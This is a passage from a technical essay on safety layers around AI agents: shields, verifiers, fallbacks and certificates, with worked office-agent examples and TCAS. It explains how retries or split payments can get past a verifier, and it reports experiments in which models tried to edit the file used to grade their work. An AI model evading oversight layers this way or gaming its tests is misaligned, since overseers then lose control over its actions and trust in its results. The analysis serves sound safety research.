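*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Whenever the agent's snake approaches a crossing, the shield scores each corridor by the risk of a collision over the next few steps, as a δ-shield would. In its strict setting, it blocks any corridor with a risk above 1%. If every corridor exceeds this limit, it allows only the safest. The paper also tested an *informed shield*,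 which penalizes the agent 100 points for every option the shield blocks, the same penalty as for losing a game.

They trained neural networks for 270,000 steps under different conditions, then had each play 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 without any shield. For an agent with rewards that encouraged risky play, the numbers of wins were:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
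|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield with a 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well behind the shield, but without it the agent that had trained without a shield was clearly the best. Wins are only an indirect measure of safety, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly, but Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions at regular intervals during training, with the shield switched off, and the same agent did best. Penalties for blocked actions helped but didn't close the gap. The researchers suggest that the penalty may come too early, since it applies to a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later rather than to the move that causes the collision.

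These results also show how a firm could overestimate the value of a layer. The agent trained behind the ordinary strict shield wins 906 games with the shield on and 698 with it off, a difference of 208. But without the shield, the developers would have trained a different agent, which wins 870 games on its own. Compared with that agent, using the shield in both training and play gains only 36 wins. This figure is uncertain, because each training method has only one result and another training run might give a different one.

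Wagener and colleagues bound how much safety is lost when a layer is removed, but their bound is useful only if the core has learned to avoid overrides, so it doesn't help here.

### Which core to compare with

Suppose the office agent's original core violates the rules in 10% of runs. The firm retrains the core with the layer in place, and the new core no longer does its own checks. On its own, it would violate the rules in 60% of runs. The layer stops 80% of these violations, so the wrapped agent violates the rules in 12% of runs. It is much safer than the new core alone, but slightly less safe than the original core.

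The coupling proof is still correct, but it compares the wrapped agent with the core it now contains. The change since the original core has two parts:

P(violation, new wrapped) − P(violation, old core) = [P(violation, new wrapped) − P(violation, new core)] + [P(violation, new core) − P(violation, old core)]

The proof guarantees that the first bracket, which is −48 percentage points here, is never positive, but it doesn't limit the second, which is +50 points. A firm could retrain its core every few months, correctly claim each time that the layer makes the agent safer, and still have more violations every year.

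The right comparison depends on the decision. If the firm is deciding whether to switch the layer off, the alternative is the new core alone, with a risk of 60%. If it is deciding whether to install the update, the alternative is the old core behind the layer, with a risk of 2% if the layer also catches 80% of that core's violations. If it wants to know whether it should have installed the layer and retrained the core behind it, the right comparison is the old core alone, with a risk of 10%.

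With a catch rate of 80%, a new core can be up to five times as risky as the old one before the new wrapped agent becomes less safe than the old core alone. Here the new core is six times as risky, so the layer would have to catch at least 83.3% of violations to match the old core, and 96.7% to match the old wrapped agent. The catch rate may also change with the core, because it depends on the kinds of violations the core commits. If the layer catches only half of the new core's violations, the new wrapped agent's risk is 30%.

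Giving the core more authority has the same effect, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose an agent drafts payments for an employee to approve, with a risk of 1%. The firm then adds a layer and, because of it, lets the agent pay suppliers directly. With this permission, the core alone would have a risk of 10%, and the wrapped agent has a risk of 2%. The theorem still holds, but the risk is twice what it was before the firm added the layer. The inequality compares the wrapped agent with its core only under the new conditions, as it does when users give a wrapped agent riskier tasks.

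### Identical overrides, different risks

Even if the layer intervenes at the same points after an update, the new core may be less safe than the old one, so developers can't check the update by comparing override logs alone. Suwandi (2026) shows this in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, which studies agents that plan with a learned approximation of an ideal model of the world. The paper is partly motivated by a design in which a mentor can take over from the agent, depending on how much reward the agent expects. Suwandi derives conditions under which the approximate agent hands over control whenever the ideal one would, but also gives a counterexample in which agreement on these decisions does not determine whether the agent avoids a harmful event.

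Suppose two cores in the office propose the same excessive payments at the same calls, so the layer overrides both in the same way. The first core makes no other mistakes. The second also deletes a file without a backup in every run, which the layer misses because its trigger only inspects payments. The override logs are identical, but the first wrapped agent has a risk of 0% and the second has a risk of 100%.

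An update also makes the firm's risk-to-go estimates out of date, since they predict what the old core would do. If the firm has a learned model of the environment, it could run the new core in the model and estimate the risk again. Suwandi bounds the error of such an estimate, averaged over the environments the model was trained on. Let η be the model's prediction error on the old core's runs, in bits per run, and choose a number c, which must be at least 1. A situation, meaning a complete history and the next action, is poorly covered if the new core reaches it more than c times as often as the old one did. The estimate of the new core's risk is then wrong by at most

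P(new core reaches a poorly covered situation) + √(½ ln 2 × c × η)

With η = 0.001 and c = 5, the second term is about 4.2 percentage points. If the new core reaches poorly covered situations in 3% of its runs, the estimate could be off by up to 7.2 points. Both terms are needed. Even a model that predicts the old core's runs perfectly can be wrong about an action that the old core never took. The bound is hard to use because the firm would need to know how often the new core reaches poorly covered situations in the real environment.

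### Bounds that survive a change of core

The choice of comparison matters less if the layer can limit the risk for any core. A layer that keeps the risk at or below 6% for every core would make the new wrapped agent safer than the original core, whose risk was 10%, however badly the retraining went. This is an absolute guarantee, which doesn't imply the relative one. Several papers from 2026 prove bounds of this kind, but these require much more of the *verifier*, the part of the layer that decides which actions to allow.

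Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that retries can raise the risk above a verifier's error rate. Suppose a verifier tests each proposal separately and lets through 5% of the dangerous ones. If its errors are independent, at least one of ten different dangerous proposals gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty proposals, the probability is 92%. Retries have this effect even if the core isn't looking for a gap in the verifier. Without independence, the probability for ten proposals can be anywhere between 5% and 50%. The absolute guarantee of 5% therefore fails, but the relative guarantee still holds, because the core alone would have carried out its first dangerous proposal.

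Wan and colleagues have the verifier produce a set of allowed actions that doesn't depend on what the core proposes. An action is *viable* if it keeps to the rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. The verifier has to limit the probability that the set contains any non-viable action. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for limiting how often any possible core can carry out a non-viable action. The worst core would know the true state of the system and pick a non-viable action whenever the set contained one, so it would carry one out exactly as often as the verifier wrongly included one. The condition isn't necessary for limiting violations, because a non-viable action doesn't always lead to one, but it is sufficient when combined with a safety argument for the fallback.

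If the probability of a mistake in the set at call t is at most αₜ, then over a run of T calls

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here η is the probability that the safety argument made in advance, including the argument for the fallback, fails. Suwandi uses η for a different quantity. With αₜ = 0.1% at each of fifty calls and η = 1%, the bound is 6%. The bound stays the same if the firm replaces the core, even halfway through a run.

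The set is easy to compute for the payment cap. It contains every payment within the recipient's remaining daily limit, and if the ledger is accurate, retrying cannot get a larger payment through. Backups are harder if the verifier has to estimate whether each one is usable. With 200 files and a 0.1% error rate for each, the probability that the set contains at least one wrongly approved deletion can be as high as 20%. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.1% without knowing how the errors are related, the verifier would need an error rate of at most 0.0005% per file.

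The core must also have no other route to the outside world, and it must not be able to enlarge the set of actions. The verifier can safely remove actions that the core didn't suggest, but it cannot skip a check just because the core reports confidence, since some possible core would always do so.

### When the verifier cannot see the difference

A verifier may not have enough information to meet these demands. Suppose deleting a file is safe if its backup is intact and unsafe if the backup is corrupted. Let α be the probability that the verifier allows the deletion when the backup is corrupted, and β the probability that it blocks the deletion when the backup is intact. Let δ measure how different the two cases look to the verifier, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

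α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the verifier has only the backup's name and size, and these are the same in both cases, δ is zero. A verifier that allows at most 1% of the unsafe deletions must then block at least 99% of the safe ones. With a test that is correct 95% of the time in either case, δ is 0.9. Allowing a deletion whenever the backup passes the test gives α = β = 5%, which is at the limit.

The system could still operate safely under this result if the verifier allowed only actions that are safe in both cases, such as moving the file to an archive, or handed over to the fallback. But a better core wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from what the verifier can observe.

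### Proving the rule for every possible action

A developer sometimes doesn't need probabilities for rules about the actions themselves. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the software through which a language model acts. They represent the model as a function with no code, so the proof has to hold for any action of the permitted types that the model could return.

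The argument has three steps.

1. They write a simplified description of the system and prove that it never breaks the rules, whatever sequence of actions it receives.
2. They prove that every step of a more detailed model of the software corresponds to a step of the simplified description with the same action.
3. It follows by induction that the detailed model never breaks the rules either.

They apply this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface that offers four types of action. Under the rules, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

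An absolute guarantee that the wrapped agent has zero risk of breaking such a rule implies the relative guarantee for that rule, because zero cannot be higher than the risk of any core, old or new. For the office agent, this could work for the payment cap, which depends only on the proposed payment and the day's earlier payments. It would not work for a rule against misleading a supplier, because that depends on what a message means.

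The guarantee requires that every effect the agent can have on the outside world pass through the verified interface, and that the written rules capture what the firm actually wants. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent is permitted to run arbitrary commands, since the verifier would then have to determine what every command does.

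Writing the rules correctly is difficult. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal descriptions and proofs, then checked them with three automatic tests for empty or undemanding specifications. In one experiment, the template for the rules didn't match the agent being verified. A version of their pipeline that could read the agent's code left the relevant record empty, so the rule about it was true by default. The specification passed all three tests and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing was checking the agent's actions against that rule.

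### Certificates from logs

Baheri and Wei use a method that allows for uncertain environments. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, such as whether it has permission to write files. Logs of earlier runs then give estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, with a margin of error. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run, starting with a risk of 1 in situations where harm has occurred and 0 in all others:

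risk bound with k steps left = highest average, over all allowed actions and all plausible probabilities, of the risk bound with k − 1 steps left

Because the analysis always assumes the most dangerous allowed action, it covers every core that stays within the layer's limits. A core that reacts to refusals needs no separate treatment, because the core and the procedure for asking it again together count as another core, and a blocked proposal doesn't change the facts that describe the situation.

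The test used a 7 × 7 grid where the true probabilities were known. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner within 16 moves without entering a block of nine unsafe squares in the middle. Each move has a 16% chance of slipping. Without a layer, the worst possible core enters the unsafe block almost every time. From 12,000 logged runs, the method produced a layer with a certified risk of at most 7.2%, within the 10% target. With that layer, the true risk for the worst core was 0.9%. In simulations of 40,000 runs per core, the worst core entered the unsafe block in 1.0% of runs, and a competent core and a random core each did so in 0.0%.

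The certificate is supposed to hold for at least 95% of the datasets that the logs might have contained. The researchers drew 100 new datasets at each of two sizes and built a layer from each. The true risk was within both the certificate and the target every time. But the method is cautious, and the layer blocked about half of the available moves. One reason is that the method uses only a fixed number of records for each action and discards the rest, because the number of records in a log can depend on earlier results. If the method could have used all the data, the layer would have blocked about a quarter of the moves.

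A second experiment shows that a certificate that applies only to the core that produced the logs can fail when that core is replaced. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei recorded 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A certificate for this agent alone gave a risk of zero and led to a layer that blocked nothing. When they replaced the agent with an adversarial one, it caused harm every time. Their own method, which treats actions that aren't in the logs as completely uncertain, blocked 4.2% of the possible combinations of situation and action, and the adversarial agent never caused harm. A simple rule that blocked anything seen fewer than ten times was just as safe but blocked 80.2%.

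They then put seven cores behind a layer built from the competent agent's logs: the agent itself and three sizes of language model, each with two settings for randomness. About a quarter of the runs contained planted instructions to do something harmful. Without the layer, between zero and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, depending on the core. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did. This also directly compares the same cores with and without a layer, and the layer made none of them less safe. The setting was simple, though, since the models had at most 7 billion parameters and could only reply with the name of one of six tools.

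The certificate assumes that the chosen facts include everything from the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the true probabilities vary with something the engineers left out, the bound has to rise by up to ½ × T × η, where T is the number of steps and η now measures how much the probabilities vary. A variation of 0.01 would add 25 percentage points over fifty calls. Engineers can detect some omissions from the logs. When the researchers removed the fact recording whether the agent has a confirmation, a statistical test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. But passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are complete.

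The environment must also respond the same way to every core. An update that comes with a new tool, or with suppliers who treat the new agent differently, would need a new certificate.

### Agents that keep learning

Some agents continue to learn after deployment, so the core may be different in every run. Qin and colleagues separate what such an agent can learn from what it is allowed to do. The operator sets the agent's permissions, and the system computes a digital fingerprint of them that anyone can check. The agent can change its memory, skills and weights, but not the permissions or the verifier. The system can tighten the permissions without the operator's digital signature, but widening them requires it.

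The probability of the agent ever exceeding its permissions is provably at most the sum of three terms: the verifier's error rate over the whole run, the probability of a failure in the surrounding software, and the probability that someone forges the fingerprint or a signature. The agent's beliefs about safety don't appear in the bound. If the agent learns a completely wrong principle from its refusals, it may waste time on proposals that the verifier rejects, but it gains no authority.

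In the experiments, two language models had to repair faulty software under pressure to pass a test. Without the verifier, one model tried in 27% of runs to edit the file used to grade its work, and the other tried in 31%. On its worst task, each model tried this in all 12 runs. With the verifier, no forbidden edit went through.

The verifier has to judge an action by what it does, whatever the agent calls it, and consider the combined effect of skills that are each harmless alone. This was feasible in the experiments because, although the agent could write to any file, its actions took effect in a file system the verifier could trace. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have such a verifier for an agent that can take any action, and they point out that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case.

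## The assumption that the fallback adds no hazard

The office agent is moving the firm's 200 client files from an old server to a new one. A contractor will wipe the old server at 6 p.m., and the firm's rules forbid losing any file. At 3 p.m., with 120 files moved, the trigger fires by mistake and a terminal fallback halts the agent. Nobody notices, and at 6 p.m. the contractor wipes the server with the other 80 files still on it. The core alone would have moved all the files by 5 p.m.

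Here the core and the randomness are the same with and without the layer, but halting causes a violation that the core would have avoided. The coupling proof rules this out by assumption.

### What the fallback must not do

An override is a *true alarm* if the core would have gone on to commit a violation in that run, and a *false alarm* otherwise. Pathwise dominance requires that the fallback never lead to a violation after a false alarm. After a true alarm, the fallback may lead to a violation every time and may do more damage than the core would have. A fallback that loses 80 files where the core would have lost one still meets the requirement, because both outcomes count as one violation.

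A developer can rarely use this freedom, because a layer that could distinguish false alarms from true ones wouldn't raise the false ones. Proving pathwise dominance therefore usually means proving that the fallback is safe wherever the trigger can fire. Whole-run dominance allows some induced violations.

Like halting, refusing a single action is cautious but can still do harm. It can even lead the agent to break the narrower rule against deleting a file that has no backup. Suppose the layer blocks a file from being copied to the new server because that server isn't on its list of approved destinations, and the core then deletes the original without checking that the copy exists. Without the layer, the copy would have gone through and the deletion would have been harmless.

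A core that checks for the copy before deleting the original can still lose the file if the layer substitutes a different action. For example, the layer might redirect the copy to a quarantine folder. The core finds the copy there and deletes the original, and a clean-up job later empties the folder.

Delay can also cause harm, as when slow inspections gave a clean-up job time to remove a backup. If an employee takes an hour to approve deleting an original, a colleague may edit it in the meantime. The deletion then destroys changes that the colleague would have made to the new copy if the original had already been gone. Physical systems have similar problems. For example, an aircraft that manoeuvres to avoid another can end up on a collision course with a third.

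### The break-even hazard

How unsafe can a fallback be before the layer does more harm than good? Let p be the core's risk, c the share of its bad runs in which the trigger fires in time, and f the share of harmless runs in which it fires. Let h be the fallback's *hazard*, the probability that a run contains a violation once the fallback has taken over. If the core resumes, h includes whatever it does next, as in the risk-to-go test. The wrapped agent's risk is then

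p(1 − c) + h × [pc + (1 − p)f]

The first term covers the violations that the trigger misses, and the second covers the runs with an override. The total is at most p exactly when

h ≤ pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

The right-hand side is the share of overrides that are true alarms, so the wrapped agent is no less safe than its core as long as the fallback's failure rate is no higher than that share.

In the earlier example, the core violates the rules in 10% of runs, and the trigger fires in 80% of those and in 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 runs, that gives 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so the fallback can fail in up to 80/125, or 64%, of overrides without making the wrapped agent less safe than the core. If the core violates the rules in only 0.1% of runs, the same trigger raises 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 runs, and the limit falls to about 1.6%.

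| Core's risk | Break-even hazard | Wrapped agent's risk if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.78% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.53% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.50% |

The last column levels off at about 0.5%, the false-alarm rate multiplied by the hazard. However safe the core is, the layer still interrupts 5% of harmless runs and causes harm in a tenth of those. With a hazard of 10%, the layer helps only if the core's risk is above about 0.7%. A firm that switches to a much safer core can therefore make a useful layer harmful, even if the layer itself stays the same.

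The hazard may also differ between true and false alarms. If it is h₁ after true alarms and h₀ after false ones, the layer prevents violations in pc(1 − h₁) of runs and induces them in (1 − p)f × h₀. Suppose the fallback for the core with a 0.1% risk fails in half of the true alarms, when things are already going wrong, but in only 1% of the false ones. The layer then prevents violations in 0.04% of runs and induces them in 0.05%, so the risk goes up.

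Testing the fallback takes more work as the core improves. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 1.6%, a developer needs about 190 overrides in a row without a failure. For the core with a risk of 0.01%, the developer needs about 1,900.

Fewer false alarms would also help. With a core risk of 0.1% and a fallback hazard of 10%, the layer removes as much risk as it adds if the trigger fires in about 0.7% of harmless runs instead of 5%.

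### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

Control engineers avoid this calculation by making sure the fallback takes over only in states from which it can keep the system safe. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots that applies this principle to the Simplex architecture. A developer supplies an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a set of safe states, and the framework generates the code that switches between the two controllers.

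The guarantee depends on timing. In the example module, a check runs every 150 milliseconds to determine whether any possible sequence of control signals could take the drone out of the safe states within the next 300 milliseconds. If one could, the safe controller takes over; otherwise, the untrusted controller stays in charge.

The proof needs three conditions.

1. Both controllers run at least once every 150 milliseconds.
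2. The safe controller, starting from any safe state, keeps the drone in safe states indefinitely.
3. Control returns to the untrusted controller only from a smaller set of states, from which no controller could leave the safe states within 300 milliseconds.

When a check triggers a switch, only 150 milliseconds have passed since the previous check, which showed that the drone would stay safe for 300 milliseconds whatever happened. The drone therefore stays safe for at least another 150 milliseconds, and the safe controller runs within that time. From then on, the second condition ensures that the drone stays safe.

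The second condition is demanding. A drone flying at full speed a centimetre from a wall cannot count as safe, because no controller can save it. The guarantee requires only that the untrusted controller's possible outputs fall within a known range. It is an absolute guarantee of zero violations, so it implies the relative one.

Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated surveillance drone for 104 hours. A safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the switch had happened but the safe controller hadn't run in time, which breaks the first condition. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes.

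If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successes, about 24% of the emergency handovers failed. By the break-even formula, the layer still did no net harm if the untrusted controller would have crashed in at least 24% of those situations. We can't determine this from the stress test, because it ran only the protected drone. The check also switches whenever the worst imaginable controller could cause a crash, so a switch doesn't mean the actual controller would have crashed. The handover may have been dangerous too, because the framework disables the untrusted controller's output at the switch and the last command stays in force until the safe controller runs.

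The protection slowed the drone. On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 with both controllers and 24 with the safe controller alone.

### Checking recovery one action at a time

Verifying a fallback for every safe state in advance can take too much computation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) checks only the state the system is about to enter. He calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can bring the system to a resting state within a fixed number of steps, without a safety violation on the way. A resting state, such as a walking robot standing upright, is one where a simple controller can keep the system safe forever.

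Before each action, the layer simulates the core's proposal and then the fallback from the resulting state. If the simulated fallback recovers, the layer allows the proposal; otherwise, the fallback acts.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. If the proposal passes the check, the next state is recoverable by definition. If it fails, the system is still in a recoverable state, and one step along the fallback's successful path leads to another recoverable state. The fallback therefore never takes over in a state from which it cannot recover. If the simulation runs out of time, the layer can reject the proposal without weakening the guarantee.

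The fallback doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, because the simulation tests it at every step. It can even be a neural network. A poor fallback makes the core less useful, since fewer states are recoverable. Bastani showed this with a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. With a fallback that could only stabilise an almost upright pole, the cart barely moved.

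Without the layer, the learned core stayed safe for the 200 steps it had trained on and travelled farther than the wrapped version. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unwrapped core visited were safe, while the wrapped version stayed safe throughout.

For the file migration, the fallback could be a plain script that copies the remaining files without sorting or renaming them. If each copy takes a minute, 80 files take 80 minutes, so the state is recoverable until 4:40 p.m. The layer would let the core work as long as the script could still finish by six, and then run the script. Halting would never be an option, because it wouldn't make the files safe.

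Bastani's proof requires an exact model of a system without randomness, but real servers sometimes time out. If the fallback script succeeds only 99% of the time from the states where it takes over, the hazard is 1% and the break-even formula applies again. A 1% hazard is acceptable for the core with a 0.1% risk, where the limit is 1.6%, but not for the core with a 0.01% risk.

### Learning to recover instead of refusing

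Most guardrails for language models consist of a trigger and a refusal. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing is not always safe for an agent. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle and refuses to steer, the car will hit it. They train a small language model, ReGuard, to act as both trigger and fallback.

ReGuard estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes the proposed action and then does everything it can to avoid failing. In the driving task, the estimate is the smallest distance to any obstacle or to the edge of the road. ReGuard allows the action if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes one from its own recovery policy. It learns this version of the recoverability check by trial and error in a simulator.

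In the first of three simulated tasks, a language model steers a car between obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard's recovery policy drove the whole way, it failed in 18.8% of runs. A controller given the car's true position failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4%.

Pandya and colleagues then wrapped ReGuard around three driving agents of different sizes, and each agent had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with any other guardrail tested. A guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it predicted a collision had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the agents alone. Pandya and colleagues call this method cheating, because a real car keeps moving when its software stops giving commands. Stopping added no hazard in the test only because it ended the simulation.

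A good recovery policy doesn't help if it takes over too late. One of the rival policies failed in only 16.2% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it hardly improved the agents' success rate when paired with a trigger that checked one step ahead, because a collision was often unavoidable by the time the trigger fired. The hazard in the break-even formula therefore depends on both the trigger and the fallback, so a developer cannot measure it by testing the fallback alone.

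In the second task, online shopping, each cart began above a $50 budget and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout, so doing nothing guaranteed a violation. In one case, with seven items worth $469.89, an ordinary language model left an expensive item for last and checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, while the ordinary small models kept four or five. Eight carts are too few for firm conclusions. The task also doesn't test wrapping, because each model worked alone.

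In the third task, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. It spoke up when it judged the driver's next action to be dangerous. The same driver took the test with and without the guardrail:

| Driver | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Responds only to urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% |

Both comparisons support the relative claim, but under easy conditions. ReGuard received the correct steering action from the controller that knew the car's true position, and only had to phrase it persuasively. The drivers were also so bad that almost any help would have improved their driving. For a core with a risk of 54.7%, a trigger like the office agent's would have a break-even hazard of 95%.

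ReGuard's own estimates were too optimistic, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the driving actions after which its recovery policy failed. Letting a proposal through cannot by itself make the wrapped agent less safe than its core. But the wrapped agent can become less safe if the trigger fires a moment later, when the core is halfway through a manoeuvre that it could have completed and the recovery policy cannot.

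### Rules that a refusal cannot break

One can also exclude the fallback's hazard by definition if one counts only harm that results from a permitted action. This is common in access control, where a system decides who may read or change what. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies a learned program that makes these decisions behind a layer that always refuses listed requests. The paper defines a violation as a grant that the organisation's policy forbids.

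The lemma assumes that the layer reads every request correctly. Under that assumption, the layer never grants a request on the list and leaves every other decision unchanged. Forbidden requests that aren't on the list are therefore just as likely to get through with the layer as without it.

They then drop the assumption. If the layer fails to recognise a listed request with probability ε, the probability of granting such a request is at most ε. Mistakenly refusing a request that isn't on the list cannot create a grant, and they count it as lost availability.

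For any given request, the layer either passes on the core's decision or refuses, so any forbidden grant by the wrapped system is also one by the core. The relative guarantee is therefore pathwise dominance, and it holds even if the list is completely wrong.

Most of their paper is about how wrong such lists are. People write them by reading the policy's description and turning each restriction into a rule. One description, for example, lets only the sales department view invoices, but a later rule also lets auditors read them. A list based only on the first restriction locks the auditors out.

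The researchers compared such lists with every possible request under two public policies that contain restrictions of this kind. One researcher had transcribed 23 restrictions, and 16 of them blocked something that the policy allows. Among the restrictions that three language models transcribed, the share was 50% to 66%. Without a check, the lists would have refused 16% to 78% of the requests that the policies grant.

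None of these refusals would appear in the rate of forbidden grants, although some could do serious harm. If a hospital system refuses to show a doctor an unconscious patient's allergies, that refusal counts only as lost availability. Sarghaleh and Hazrati recommend checking each restriction against the full policy before using it, which took about a tenth of a second for all five policies in their study. Their check also found the opposite problem, since 12 of the 113 restrictions that the language models wrote applied to no request.

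The office agent's rules differ in whether inaction can break them. The table assumes that refusing one action leaves the core's later actions unchanged.

| Rule | Halting the run | Refusing one action |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the daily payment cap | Cannot break it | Cannot break it |
| Never delete a file without a backup | Cannot break it | Can, if the refused action was the backup |
| Pay every invoice by its due date | Can break it | Can break it |

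If the core reacts to a refusal, even the payment cap may fail. For example, the agent was refused a €60 licence and then bought it in two instalments of €50.

Under Alshiekh and colleagues' definition, the deadline in the third row is a safety rule like the others, because no later action can repair the run once the due date has passed. Whether halting counts as harmless also depends on how a rule is worded. In the failed migration, the agent kept the rule against deleting files without a backup, but the firm broke its rule that no file may be lost. A developer who wants to call halting harmless has to choose the first wording and accept that the 80 lost files don't count.

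### What a wrapped agent inherits from its fallback

Some proofs try to transfer a good property of the fallback to the wrapped agent. This property is the fallback's overall risk in the result by Wagener and colleagues, and its ability to reach a goal and stay there in the universal policy wrapper of Malaniya and colleagues.

The wrapper uses a *critic*, a learned estimate of how much reward the core will earn from the current state. The core acts when this estimate exceeds the previous record by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, the fallback acts, apart from a small probability, shrinking over time, that the core acts instead.

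Malaniya and colleagues prove the main result in the 2025 version of the paper as follows. The critic's estimate has an upper limit, so it can exceed its previous best by the fixed amount only finitely many times. The probabilities of the random turns have a finite sum, so with probability one there are only finitely many of those too. After the core's last turn, the fallback stays in control and reaches the goal with at least the probability it guarantees from any state.

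The proof doesn't restrict what the core does during its turns. If the critic's estimate can rise from 0 to 50 and each new record must be at least 1 higher, the core gets up to 50 turns. If the probability of giving it a turn at random starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the core gets up to 10 more on average. Any of these actions could be a violation. In one test environment, an underwater vehicle should avoid a contaminated zone on its way to an opening at the surface, but the theorem only covers whether it reaches the opening.

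The 2025 version described the wrapper's settings as a balance between performance and safety. In the 2026 revision, Malaniya and colleagues replaced "safety" with the goal-reaching property and now write that the wrapper "does not detect or prevent violations of state or input constraints". The revision does bound the probability that the system strays farther than R from its goal within T steps. This probability is at most (T + 1) × Δ/R, where Δ is a bound on the average distance from the goal at any time. Over fifty steps, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when R is more than 51 times Δ.

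The theorem also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state. In the file migration, no fallback can recover a lost file, so none meets this condition if the goal is to have all 200 files on the new server. If the goal is only to empty the old server, a fallback could reach it even if files were lost.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a result about harm itself. The fallback is a group of mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. The core is an idealised reinforcement learner that weighs many possible models of its environment. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models also allow for a very large loss. After a long period of high rewards, the learner therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot.

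When the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for the next step. Mentors also take over at random for longer periods so the agent can learn from them. These periods slowly become rarer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, mentors still act about 70% of the time around the millionth step under the theorem's schedule.

They prove that the agent, when acting on its own plan, never causes an event that a sufficiently short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused one like it. For example, if a short program can recognise the deletion of a file without a backup, the agent won't delete such a file until a mentor has. Once a mentor has done so, even by accident, this result no longer prevents the agent from doing the same.

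The result doesn't imply the relative guarantee, because it compares the agent with its mentors, not with the agent running alone. It also doesn't limit what a mentor does after taking over. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that mentors don't have to recognise every catastrophe, as long as they know a safe action. Someone who takes over halfway through a task may not know one. If an employee takes over the file migration at 4:40 p.m. and needs half an hour to work out which files are still missing, the last copy will finish at 6:30, half an hour after the contractor wipes the server.

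## Measuring prevented and induced violations in paired runs

A developer who can't prove that a fallback is harmless can still test the wrapped agent. As in the coupling proof, the developer simulates each scenario twice from the same random inputs, once with the layer and once without, then counts the violations the layer prevented and those it induced. Aviation engineers test collision-avoidance systems this way and report the two kinds of outcome separately.

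### How TCAS works

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last safeguard in case air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. According to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft once a second. Most replies contain the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates its distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. It then predicts collisions by extending both flight paths in straight lines. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, it warns the pilots about the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory* 15 to 35 seconds beforehand, telling them how fast to climb or descend.

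TCAS chooses the advisory in three steps.

1. It compares a climb with a descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. The calculation assumes that the pilots react after five seconds and that the other aircraft flies straight on.
2. It picks the smallest change in vertical speed that still leaves enough distance, which is 400 feet in Kuchar and Drumm's example.
3. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. If both have chosen the same direction, the unit with the lower address number keeps its choice.

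The pilots and controllers correspond to the core, the threat detection to the trigger, and the advised manoeuvre to the fallback. But TCAS cannot fly the aircraft, so the fallback works only if the pilots follow it. After the encounter, the pilots return to their planned route, so the core resumes.

### Half a million simulated encounters

A violation here is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The standard measure of safety is the *risk ratio*:

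risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

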